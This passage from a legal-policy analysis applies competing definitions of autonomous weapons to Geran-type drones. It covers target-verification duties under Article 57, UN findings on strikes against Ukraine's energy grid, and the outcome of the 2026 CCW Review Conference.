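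| Fixed coordinates, alterable route | Semi-autonomous: the software changes only the path | Not autonomous: the trigger is the same | Not autonomous: navigation is not one of the three functions |
| In-flight retargeting | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive if an operator guides the drone by hand | Not autonomous: a person chooses the new target | Not autonomous: a person identifies and selects |
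| Lock-on | Semi-autonomous: the software homes in on a target the operator selected | Not autonomous: the operator chose the object | Not autonomous: the software only follows the object |
| Onboard target selection | Autonomous, unless an operator selected a specific target group | Autonomous: a match with a target profile triggers the strike | Autonomous, unless people determined a specific target or group |

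None of the three definitions counts the drones in the first four rows as autonomous weapons, because people choose the target in each case. The directive calls such weapons "semi-autonomous", while the ICRC and GGE definitions exclude them without naming a separate category.

The result for alterable routes is the most certain of the four, since none of the definitions depends on how a weapon reaches its target. Türkiye also stated that another paragraph of the report doesn't rule out autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits a person has authorised.

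Whether a drone that retargets in flight counts as autonomous depends on what the operator does. If software picks a car and the operator must approve the attack, a person still makes the selection. If software picks the car and attacks unless the operator objects, the drone is autonomous under the US directive even though somebody is watching. It probably also counts as autonomous under paragraph 25, because it can attack without intervention. Video from the drone might look the same in both cases.

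Tracking software that has locked on to a lorry may lose it under a bridge and pick up a different one on the other side. The drone would then hit a lorry the operator didn't select, but this tracking error doesn't show that the weapon can choose targets. It would be different if engineers had programmed the drone to look for a similar vehicle whenever it lost the first.

The definitions disagree mainly about the last row. The US directive and paragraph 25 could both exclude a weapon that picks its target from within a "specific group". The ICRC's definition, at least on its face, includes such a weapon because the user still doesn't know which object it will hit.

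### Recognition software that the crew has switched off

Suppose a factory installs area-search software on every new Geran-5, but one crew turns the software off and sends its drone to a substation's coordinates. Is the drone an autonomous weapon during that flight?

A drone that can select targets onboard but is sent to strike preprogrammed coordinates is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because no sensor match triggers the strike. The definition is based on what a weapon does, and on such a flight the drone does the same thing as a basic Geran-2.

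The US definitions could place this drone in either category. It "can" select targets if a crew turns the software on, which suggests it is autonomous, but on this flight the crew intends it to attack only the substation, which suggests it is semi-autonomous. The directive, annotated in Scharre (2023), covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", but that clause applies to both categories. The words "once activated" may resolve the question. If activation means launch in a particular mode, and nobody can change the mode afterwards, then this drone can't select targets once activated.

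Paragraph 25 more naturally includes the drone, because the software is on board and the Chair's understanding is that the characterisation depends on capability. The crew could reply that the exception applies because they determined a specific target. This reply is weak, because it would make the characterisation depend on use, so the same drone could be an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on another.

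Paragraph 25 would cover too many drones if capability included anything a drone could do with new software. Almost any drone with a camera and a programmable computer could search for targets if someone loaded the right program, so many hobby drones would count once they were armed. A sensible limit would be to count functions that a crew can turn on in the field and exclude software that nobody has installed. The Chair's recorded understandings don't go into this detail.

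A drone whose search software starts by itself when the radio link fails is an autonomous weapon under the US directive and paragraph 25 from launch, even while the link is working, because it can select and attack a target without another human decision. It should also count under the ICRC's definition, since the crew has launched a weapon that a sensor match may trigger.

A definition based on capability is also easier for investigators to apply. They could classify a drone under paragraph 25 from its recovered software, while the ICRC's test may require a record of the flight.

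### A stored picture that matches the wrong building

Planners choose an apartment block that they believe houses a command post and load a picture of it onto a drone. The drone arrives 170 metres off course, compares the picture with its camera feed, and flies into the block next door.

Hitting the wrong building doesn't by itself make the drone autonomous. Under the US directive, the drone was intended to engage only the building that people had selected, even though it failed to do so. Under paragraph 25, the planners determined a specific target, although they were wrong about which building the drone would hit. The ICRC refers to a generalised target profile, and a picture of one building is too specific to be one.

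However, the software has a larger role in selecting the target in this strike than it seems to. An error of 170 metres in any direction leaves about nine hectares in which the chosen building might be, enough room for many apartment blocks. The software compares several of them with the picture and picks the best match, much as it would in an area search, except that the planners expect only one building to match.

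That expectation has to be realistic. If the neighbourhood contains eight buildings with the same design, the picture fits all eight, and the software may select one because of the light or the angle of approach. The planners have then loaded a description of a class of buildings, even if they meant to specify one. They could tie the attack to one building by adding a unique detail, such as its position relative to a river, or by requiring the drone to abandon the attack if two buildings match equally well.

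The definitions were not written with image matching in mind, and they give no figure for how distinctive an image has to be. A reasonable test is how many objects within the drone's reach the software could accept as a match. If only one could match, people have chosen the target. If eight could, the software does part of the selecting, and the case for calling the drone autonomous is much stronger under all three definitions.

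### An area that holds one likely target

A reconnaissance aircraft photographs an air-defence launcher in a farmyard. The crew gives a drone a 200-by-200-metre search area around the launcher and a target profile for that type of launcher. The area contains only one launcher, so the software does not have to choose between targets.

The US directive counts homing weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the space in which it can detect targets, when it switches on. An attack on a small farmyard with one known launcher fits this clause well. Paragraph 25's exception would probably also apply, because the crew determined a specific target, but the software's ability to search could still bring the drone under the definition, as with the switched-off program.

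Now suppose the crew has no photograph and draws the same square because launchers often hide in farmyards. Nobody has selected a launcher, because nobody knows whether one is there. The drone is now autonomous under all three definitions, although its software, profile and search area are the same and only the crew's knowledge has changed.

The ICRC's explanation is hard to apply to the version with the photograph. The crew chose a particular launcher, which suggests that the drone isn't autonomous. But the profile describes launchers in general, and a match with it triggers the strike, which suggests that the drone is autonomous. If the launcher drives away and another of the same type takes its place, the drone will attack the second one even though nobody chose it.

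Distance makes this worse, as Ireland's delegate warned. The US clause about seekers concerns what they are likely to detect when they switch on, so planners can't satisfy it with a photograph alone. They would also need reason to believe that the launcher will stay where it is, which they would rarely have for a long flight.

### A list of fallback targets

Planners enter coordinates for a substation, a fuel depot and a bridge. If the drone can't reach the substation, it flies to the depot, and if it can't reach the depot either, it flies to the bridge. The flight computer determines which of the three the drone hits, so in a limited sense it selects the target.

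All three definitions still exclude this drone, because people selected every place on the list. Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may prioritize among targets that an operator has selected. The drone also lacks the trigger in the ICRC's definition, because it responds to its fuel level or position, not to anything it detects at the target.

The answer is less clear if the drone uses its camera to choose from the list. It might fly past the substation, detect that an earlier drone has already wrecked it, and continue to the depot. Under the US directive and paragraph 25, the three sites are still a group that people determined. Under the ICRC's definition, the drone is arguably autonomous, because what its sensor detects affects where it strikes, and the planners don't know which site that will be. This argument isn't very strong for a list of three fixed sites, since the planners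 have considered each one. It is stronger for a list of 300, because they may have looked at some sites for only a few seconds.

A target list can also include descriptions of targets instead of locations. A drone instructed to attack "the substation, otherwise any fuel lorry within 5 km" starts with a preprogrammed attack and searches the area for a lorry if it does not attack the substation. The second instruction makes the drone autonomous under all three definitions. Under paragraph 25, it counts as autonomous even if it hits the substation and never searches for a lorry.

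### When one machine finds the target and another attacks it

The table assumes that an operator sends the new coordinates when a Geran changes target in flight. A reconnaissance drone with recognition software could also send them, with no person in between. The Geran would still only fly to a point on the map.

Viewed alone, this Geran isn't autonomous. But paragraph 25 covers weapons and components "operating together", so the reconnaissance drone, the radio link and the Geran could form one autonomous weapon system. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that this phrase limited the characterisation to parts with a meaningful link to the weapon, which would exclude, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery can fire without it. He thinks the new wording allows much looser combinations,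 whose parts may change from one attack to the next. The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms that delegations understood differently.

Sari's argument fits the plain words better, because things can operate together without having been built for each other. But the reconnaissance drone and the Geran should count under either wording, since one finds the target and the other couldn't attack it without the coordinates. The wording matters more for something like a relay drone that happens to pass the message along, or a mobile phone mast that helps determine the Geran's position.

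CSIS argues that the US definition needs a similar change, so that a whole chain of sensors, software and weapons can count as a single weapon system. If software on the ground picks a building from satellite images before launch and loads its coordinates into a Geran-2 without human review, no person has selected the target. The drone then no longer fits the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, even though the aircraft itself is the same as when human planners choose the target.

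## When must a human judge whether a strike is lawful?

People must judge whether an attack is lawful even when the weapon does not count as autonomous. A preprogrammed Geran-2 falls outside all three definitions of an autonomous weapon, but using one to attack a school full of children is still illegal. If people choose the target, they can finish this judgement before launch. If the drone finds its own target, lawyers disagree about how much of the judgement people can make before launch and whether software may make the rest.

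### What Article 57 requires

The main duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the treaty.

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature. A hotel becomes one through its use when troops move in, and normally becomes civilian again when they leave.

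Planners must also weigh the expected harm to civilians. An attack on a military target is still illegal if this harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Indirect harm counts if planners can reasonably foresee it, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains. If a strike on a power station will probably stop the pumps that supply a town's water, planners must consider how losing that water would harm civilians.

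Facts can change after people have approved an attack. They must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. They cannot do this once a basic Geran-2 has been launched.

Article 57 also requires attackers to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, to warn civilians if circumstances permit, and, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

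"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, governments rejected a stricter draft that required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, because they thought it unrealistic. So a commander who checks properly but misidentifies a target has not necessarily broken the law. Skipping a feasible check does break it, even if the target turns out to be a barracks.

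States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

Governments have also disagreed about who has to verify the target. When they negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically do this. The British manual now extends the duty to individual soldiers if they have discretion over how to carry out the attack. By that standard, a pilot who picks a target over a Geran's video link has to verify it, but a technician who types in coordinates on someone else's orders probably doesn't.

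### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Characterising the target in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective and whether any rule protects it.
4. Confirming that the specific object about to be attacked is the one that this assessment describes.

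He calls the confirmation "individuation", and his argument depends on it. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives still doesn't know whether the object on the screen is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. The treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which he reads as specific people and objects rather than classes of them. Courts have read it similarly. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal did not consider it enough that enemy forces might have been in the area. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

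If people have preselected the target, they can complete all four parts before launch because they know which object they mean to hit. But coordinates alone don't reliably confirm a mobile target.

If the weapon selects the target, people can decide before launch that a class of objects is lawful to attack, build the target profile and set how closely an object must match it. They can't confirm the specific object because nobody has chosen one yet, so the weapon's software has to do that after launch.

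How reliably a target profile picks out lawful targets depends on the weapon. The Harpy searches for radar signals, and the signal it detects is also what marks the object as a hostile radar, so there is little room for its profile to differ from the law. It also attacks as soon as it confirms a match, so the identification has no time to go out of date. Sari contrasts it with an imagined use of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition, in which the bomb searches an area for several types of vehicle. The software would identify vehicles by appearance, which is only a proxy for the facts that make them lawful targets, since an army lorry and a removal lorry may have the same chassis.

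People can't finish weighing the civilian harm from a strike before the weapon selects a target, because they would need to know what it will hit and who will be nearby.

### The ICRC's case for deciding everything by activation

The ICRC, by contrast, argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Since an autonomous weapon acts by itself after activation, people have to make every legal judgement before they activate it.

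The ICRC also treats activation as the start of the attack, although it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. It compares the weapon to a mine, since some rules that usually govern attacks already apply when soldiers lay one.

Under this approach, the crew must be satisfied when activating the weapon that any strike it could make while active will be lawful, whatever triggers the strike and wherever in the search area it falls. They must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only within strict limits, such as a small area, a short time and no civilians nearby. It points out that armies already use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and usually under supervision.

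The crew still has work to do after launch if it can communicate with the weapon. The ICRC wants a person to be able to monitor the situation and deactivate an autonomous weapon, so that they can carry out the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

### Sari's objections and the best reply

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his paper, Sari raises three objections.

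He argues that technical and legal tasks are hard to separate. The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical work, but software that collects images and scores how well they match a profile is gathering information and assessing its reliability. Both tasks are part of the legal duty to verify.

His main objection is that the duty is to verify a specific object, and at activation there isn't one yet. The duty must therefore continue after launch, whatever the crew decided beforehand.

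He also thinks the ICRC's position conflicts with its own standards. The ICRC wants attackers to keep gathering and analysing information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack begins at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets has to do this itself from then on.

Sari argues that the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, because people would have to complete every legal judgement before activation but could never confirm the target by then. A few scholars accept this conclusion. The ICRC does not, since it wants to ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

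The ICRC's best reply is that people can verify a target without knowing which one the weapon will hit, as long as they have verified every candidate. If a crew sends a drone over a fenced tank park and has established that everything there that fits the target profile is an enemy tank, the software determines only which of those lawful targets the drone hits.

This reply also helps answer the other objections. The ICRC doesn't forbid people to rely on machines for technical tasks, but it says people must judge whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to be lawful. A human supervisor could do some of the checking after activation. The ICRC objects to classifying objects as military in advance, but it makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature. The Lieber Institute article doesn't mention this exception.

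But the reply works only if nothing new can enter the search area. If civilian vehicles can drive in, the crew has no longer checked every candidate target and has to rely on the software to tell them apart. Sari therefore describes more accurately what happens after launch. The ICRC's rule is more useful to a crew deciding whether to launch, because that may be the last decision they can make.

### One depot, three drones

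Suppose an army stores artillery shells in a rented warehouse on the edge of a town. A furniture business uses the warehouse next door, and there is a bus stop on the road outside. The attackers are 900 km away. They have intercepted radio messages about the shells and have a satellite photograph that will be 12 hours old at launch.

For a drone with fixed coordinates, the planners gather the photograph and the messages, and consider whether the messages could be a deception. They conclude that the warehouse is a military objective because of how it is used. They then check that the coordinates are those of the warehouse and not the furniture business. They weigh the danger to guards and neighbours, including from the shells exploding, and time the attack for the early morning, when the bus stop should be empty.

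Sari and the ICRC agree about this drone. People can complete all four parts of verification before launch, and the ICRC's paper doesn't cover drones that fly to a target people have chosen.

If the army removes the shells during the flight, the drone may hit a civilian building. The planners haven't necessarily broken the law if they checked as recently as was feasible and had no reason to expect the move. If the messages said that lorries would collect the shells that night, the planners should have waited or chosen another weapon. The ICRC argues that attackers can't use an autonomous weapon as an excuse for skipping precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. The same reasoning seems to apply here, so planners who had a drone with a working video link might have had to use it.

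As the second drone approaches, its operator sees three lorries leaving the yard and wants to redirect the drone to attack them. They are a new target, so the operator has to verify them from the beginning, perhaps within a minute. The picture may not be good enough to show whether they are carrying shells or furniture. If someone steered a Geran into the moving train near Korosten, that person had to make a similar judgement during the flight.

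If the operator is unsure about the lorries, they may have to abandon both targets, because the warehouse, the original target, may have stopped being a military objective when the shells left.

The operator can also respond to changes around the target. If a bus has stopped outside, the operator might suspend the attack by having the drone circle until the bus leaves. Sari and the ICRC have no reason to disagree about this drone either, because a person still chooses the target. That person makes the judgement later than with fixed coordinates, and has less time to make it.

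The crew gives the third drone a 5 by 5 km square around the depot to search and a profile of the army's lorries. On Sari's analysis, the crew has decided that army lorries are lawful targets, and the drone has to find a lorry and confirm that it belongs to the army. Its camera can show the lorry's shape but not its cargo or who employs the driver. If the furniture business uses the same model, the software can't verify the target, and the crew shouldn't delegate verification to it.

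The ICRC's approach leads to the same answer sooner. The crew can expect civilian lorries to enter the square and trigger a strike, so they can't be satisfied at launch that every possible strike will be lawful. The ICRC gives a very similar example, in which a weapon searches for troop carriers but civilian vehicles could also trigger it, and calls such an attack indiscriminate.

| Part of verification | Fixed coordinates | Redirected drone | Drone searching for lorries |
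|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Planners, before launch | Operator, during the flight | Crew before launch, then the drone |
| Assess its reliability | Planners, before launch | Operator, during the flight | Crew sets the threshold, software scores the match |
| Characterise the target in law | Planners, before launch | Operator, during the flight | Crew, but only for the class |
| Confirm the specific object | Planners, before launch | Operator, during the flight | Software, during the flight |

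Even if the drone recognised army lorries perfectly, someone or something would still have to weigh the harm to civilians from hitting one beside a bus stop. The Lieber Institute article sets out three options. The drone could return the decision to a person, which takes time and needs a working long-range link. Software could weigh the harm itself, which is widely agreed to be beyond current systems. Or the drone could break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian property that the strike might harm, but it would then rarely attack anything near a town.

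If the crew instead sends the drone to look for tanks inside a closed military base, both approaches could allow the attack. They would differ over a future drone that could tell army lorries from civilian ones more reliably than a human pilot watching poor video. Sari accepts that software could do all four parts of verification if it were accurate enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. He adds that, other things being equal, people must verify the target if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the software. The ICRC would still object, because nobody had judged beforehand that every possible strike in the square would be lawful.

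### Information that ages during the flight

The photograph of the depot will be 17 hours old when a Geran-2 arrives. The law sets no maximum age for intelligence, but Sari notes that under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, an approved target list is not proof of verification. Attackers need sufficiently current intelligence and must keep reassessing the target. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere.

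How recent a photograph of a target must be depends on how quickly the facts that make the target lawful can change. A 17-hour-old photograph of stored shells is probably good enough if the army moves them once a month, but it proves little if the army moves them every night. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A drone five hours away is a poor weapon against such a bus unless someone can check the bus again just before impact.

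Planners also have to estimate who will be near the target at impact, so the time of day matters. *Three days of daylight drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russian drones attacked Kyiv in daylight on three days in early December 2026, and that UN monitors called the strikes among the most intense since 2022. Planners who send drones over a capital at midday should expect people in the streets, even without camera footage.

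### Hundreds of drones and little time for each target

Russia reportedly launched 464 long-range drones and 22 missiles during the night of 24–25 November 2025 (UN Ukraine, *Civilian Casualties Mount as Russian Armed Forces Step Up Attacks*, 2025). President Zelensky said Russia used more than 3,500 drones, bombs and missiles in one week in late November 2026 (Hyatt, *Russia attacked Ukraine with over 3,500 drones, bombs, missiles in past week*, 2026).

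An attack requires fewer legal judgements than it has drones, because many drones may share a target and some are decoys. Suppose that 464 drones attack in groups of ten, with one target per group, which makes about 46 targets. If ten officers each spend an eight-hour shift reviewing the plans, each target gets about an hour and three quarters of one officer's time. That could be plenty for a refinery they have studied for months.

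The last check is much harder. If fresh images arrive an hour before launch and one team has to review all 46 targets, it has 78 seconds for each. In that time a reviewer could notice that a warehouse has burned down, but would struggle to work out whether the lorries outside belong to the army. The real figures for Russian planning staffs may be very different, but a larger salvo still requires more people or leaves less attention for each target. Since the attackers choose the size of the salvo, they can't treat the lack of time as forced on them by the enemy. They could launch fewer drones, or only those whose targets they have rechecked.

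Operators who steer drones have even less time to judge whether a strike is lawful, because they make their decisions near the end of the flight. Planners can spend weeks preparing an attack on fixed sites, but an operator who spots an unexpected vehicle must decide before the drone runs out of fuel or the defenders stop it.

Someone also has to judge the whole wave of strikes. A planner assessing one substation may foresee a short power cut in one district. If other planners have chosen 40 more substations for the same night, power may fail across the country and repair crews won't be able to keep up. Each planner could conclude that their own strike does limited harm, even though the combined effect is easy to foresee. The commander who approves the wave is best placed to weigh that effect.

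### UN findings on targets that people chose

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power and heating systems in the winter of 2025–26 caused harm on this scale. UN Ukraine's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* describes systematic, repeated attacks on energy sites, often with hundreds of weapons at once. At times civilians had only a couple of hours of electricity a day. Many went without heating for weeks while temperatures fell below −20°C. The outages also cut off water in tall buildings and disrupted healthcare.

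UN monitors concluded that strikes on energy sites seem to have broken basic rules of the law of war, according to UN Ukraine. This conclusion isn't limited to Russian strikes. The monitors had also described Ukrainian attacks on electricity and heating in Russia's Belgorod region.

A power station can be a military objective, for example if it supplies an arms factory. But not every energy site is a military objective, and attacking one that is may still be unlawful if the blackout would harm civilians excessively. According to Gwara Media, the UN found that the scale of the attacks on Ukraine's energy network suggested an intention to disable it. If that was the aim, planners are unlikely to have checked the military value of each site separately.

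These sites don't move, so people had time to assess and choose them before launch. The UN findings cover missiles as well as drones and don't identify how each weapon was guided, but nothing in them suggests that the attacks needed software that picks its own targets. People could have chosen the targets of attacks that appear to have been illegal.

Casualty figures are weaker evidence of illegality, because a lawful attack can also kill civilians, but they do show how many civilians these judgements can affect. In October 2026, long-range missiles and drones killed 177 civilians and injured 1,108, which was 55% of all the civilian casualties that the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified that month (*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, 2026).

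A live picture doesn't guarantee restraint either. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine investigated Russian attacks along the right bank of the Dnipro, which used short-range drones, not Gerans. It concluded that the attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population (UN News, 2025). The investigators examined about 500 videos and interviewed 226 people, according to *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (Global Issues, 2025). They also investigated Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians but couldn't reach a conclusion, partly because they had no access to the occupied areas.

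The commission found that the operators could watch and track their targets in real time, according to UN Ukraine. The operators used this current information, which a Geran-2's planners lack, to pursue their victims, sometimes over long distances, and drop explosives on them.

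## Would the international rules under discussion restrict these drones?

The rules that states are discussing in Geneva would not restrict a Geran that can only fly to stored coordinates, however its planners use it. If Russia accepted the rules, they would restrict a Geran that searches for its own targets. None of the rules is law yet. The GGE's September 2026 report sets out "elements" for a possible instrument, and in November the CCW's member states gave the group two more years to write one, without deciding whether it will be binding.

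### What the September elements ask for

The elements apply only to weapons that fit the characterisation in paragraph 25. A week after the GGE adopted them, its Chair summarised them for the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to a United Nations transcript. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies, set out related prohibitions, and require human judgement and control. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The risk measures are based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects.

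The most important prohibition for these drones is on weapons with unpredictable effects. According to the ICRC, the July draft banned the use of autonomous weapons if their users can't anticipate and limit the effects as humanitarian law requires. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version still restricts weapons that cannot comply with that law. Sending a drone to find and attack army lorries where civilians drive the same model would break both such a rule and existing law, since the ICRC regards the draft's prohibition as an expression of the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

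The wording on human control changed during the talks. The GGE on LAWS's rolling text of 18 December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which suggests that how much control is needed depends on where and how people use the weapon. In September Türkiye's delegate referred to the requirement simply as "control and human judgment", and neither phrase specifies how much control is enough.

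If a drone has no data link, people can exercise all of this control only through limits they set before launch. The group's 2023 report called for limits on target types and on an operation's duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A United Nations transcript shows that the Chair told delegates on 3 September 2026 that part of the revised draft was essentially in line with the 2023 language, with clarifications to make it practical.

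Limits on area and duration matter for long-range drones because they can search more ground than a crew can know well. A drone flying at 180 km/h with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide would scan 7.5 square kilometres in five minutes and 90 in an hour. A crew might know about every vehicle in the smaller area if it is a closed military base, but probably not in the larger one. The 2023 report set no maximum area or duration, so planners would have to work out for each attack how far and how long the drone may search.

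The elements also call for legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Türkiye is not a party. Its delegate said on 4 September that each state would carry out reviews according to its own obligations, a United Nations transcript shows. A useful review of a Geran with search software would measure how often the software mistakes civilian lorries for military ones, including at night and in fog.

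### What the negotiators took out

Some stricter rules were dropped before adoption. Under the December text, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair removed a paragraph on this subject on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. Russia got its first Shaheds from Iran, so a rule on transfers could matter for later models with search software, though it would not have covered the first ones.

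Human Rights Watch says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. The final version doesn't mention design and development, ethical considerations, or the qualities of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It still requires people to understand a weapon's effects, but Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that people need those four qualities to do so adequately.

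The December text also restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The July draft dropped this limit. The ICRC asked states to restore it and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of illegal attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

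### Türkiye's reading on navigation and self-protection

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that it understands paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including navigation and self-protection. It added that human control need not mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. This is one state's interpretation, and the Chair agreed only to record it.

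The interpretation makes no difference for most Gerans, because a drone that dives at stored coordinates is outside the elements even if it navigates by camera or dodges an interceptor. The interpretation matters for a drone that also searches for targets, because its crew could let it choose its own path and evade interceptors if someone had authorised this in advance.

A government could read the words more broadly. A Geran armed with an air-to-air missile might protect itself by firing at a helicopter with people on board, which is very different from swerving. If "mission parameters" include a search area and a target profile, prior authorisation could also cover the search for targets. Türkiye's only examples were navigation and self-protection, so the narrower reading is more natural, but negotiators would have to write it into the text to rule out the broader one.

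### Which attacks would the elements cover?

The table assumes that each drone can do only what its row describes. The last column shows the added effect of the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to those that are military by nature.

| Attack | Do the elements apply? | Would the ICRC's limit allow the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A Geran-2 flies to a substation's coordinates | No | The limit doesn't apply |
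| An operator steers a Geran into a train | No | The limit doesn't apply |
| A Harpy searches for air-defence radars | Yes | Yes |
| A drone searches an area for tanks | Yes | Yes |
| A drone searches an area for substations | Yes | No, because a substation is not military by nature |
| A drone searches an area for propane tanks | Yes | No, for the same reason |

The answer in the first row would be the same even if the planners entered a hospital's coordinates. Deliberately attacking a hospital full of patients is a war crime under existing rules rather than those under discussion.

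The adopted elements would not ban the searches in the lower rows outright. A crew could still send a drone after tanks if it limited the search's area and duration enough to anticipate the effects. For substations and propane tanks, the elements leave the crew to judge whether each object the drone might hit is a lawful target. The ICRC's limit would forbid such searches, including the kind that Ukrainian officials say the Molniya carried out in Zaporizhzhia.

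The elements could also cover a Geran-2 as part of a larger system if recognition software on another machine sends it coordinates without human review. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that, read literally, paragraph 25 could include a component merely because it can contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to legally review sensors and analysis software that are not themselves weapons. He thinks it is probably unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

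### The November Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Jurist reported. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a mandate that the others support. The conference instead asked the GGE to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

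Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia objected on procedural grounds and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

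Other states had set out their positions in September. Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain wanted one with broad support. Austria warned that another mandate only to hold discussions would not resolve the outstanding issues.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's parties in August 2026, and Human Rights Watch reported 70, a majority, in early September. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes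 these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the headline may overstate their commitment.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC, which had asked for treaty negotiations in 2027, regretted the result, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Thöni has a point, because the new mandate is for an instrument, while the previous one was only for elements. But the states that opposed a treaty in November can oppose one again in 2028, and a protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

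Critics say the consensus rule lets some participants block substantial progress, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind those two countries, which make the Geran and LUCAS respectively. Russia told the preparatory committee that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

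### Is existing law enough?

Russia opposes new rules, arguing that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The first part is partly right. The strikes on Ukraine's energy system that UN monitors criticised were already illegal under existing rules. An army that ignores its duty to verify targets, even those its planners have studied for months, is unlikely to become more careful because a new protocol repeats that duty.

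The argument is weaker where lawyers disagree about what the law requires. Sari thinks sufficiently accurate software could verify a target, while the ICRC says people have to make the legal judgement. If each state chooses its own answer, two armies could use the same drone in the same way while only one of them considers it legal. Austria wants common rules for this reason and warns against "a myriad of national approaches". Russia wants each state to decide what form control takes, which would preserve the disagreement.

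The claim about reducing harm may prove true for some weapons. Picture matching, for example, can make a strike more accurate. But a drone can use picture matching without choosing its own target, so the gain in accuracy is a poor argument against restricting drones that do choose their own targets.

The adopted elements add less to existing law than speeches on either side suggest. Türkiye insists that the references to human control create no new legal standard. The ICRC wants its additional limits included so that the text does more than restate humanitarian law. If the final instrument leaves those limits out, it may change little for a crew that already obeys the law.

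### Should the rules reach further?

The best reason to exclude fixed-coordinate drones from the rules is that people choose the targets. Planners can complete the legal judgement before launch, and investigators can ask who chose the coordinates. A rule that required someone to watch every long-range weapon until impact would also ban many cruise missiles. Countries that own such missiles would almost certainly reject the rule, and the CCW could not adopt it without their agreement.

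People appear to have chosen the targets in the worst documented attacks on Ukraine's power network, so rules that apply only to drones that select their own targets would not cover those attacks. The harm they caused is a good reason to enforce the existing law on civilian harm more strictly. It is a weaker reason to broaden the rules by widening the definition of an autonomous weapon, because calling a Geran-2 autonomous would hide the planners' role in the attack.

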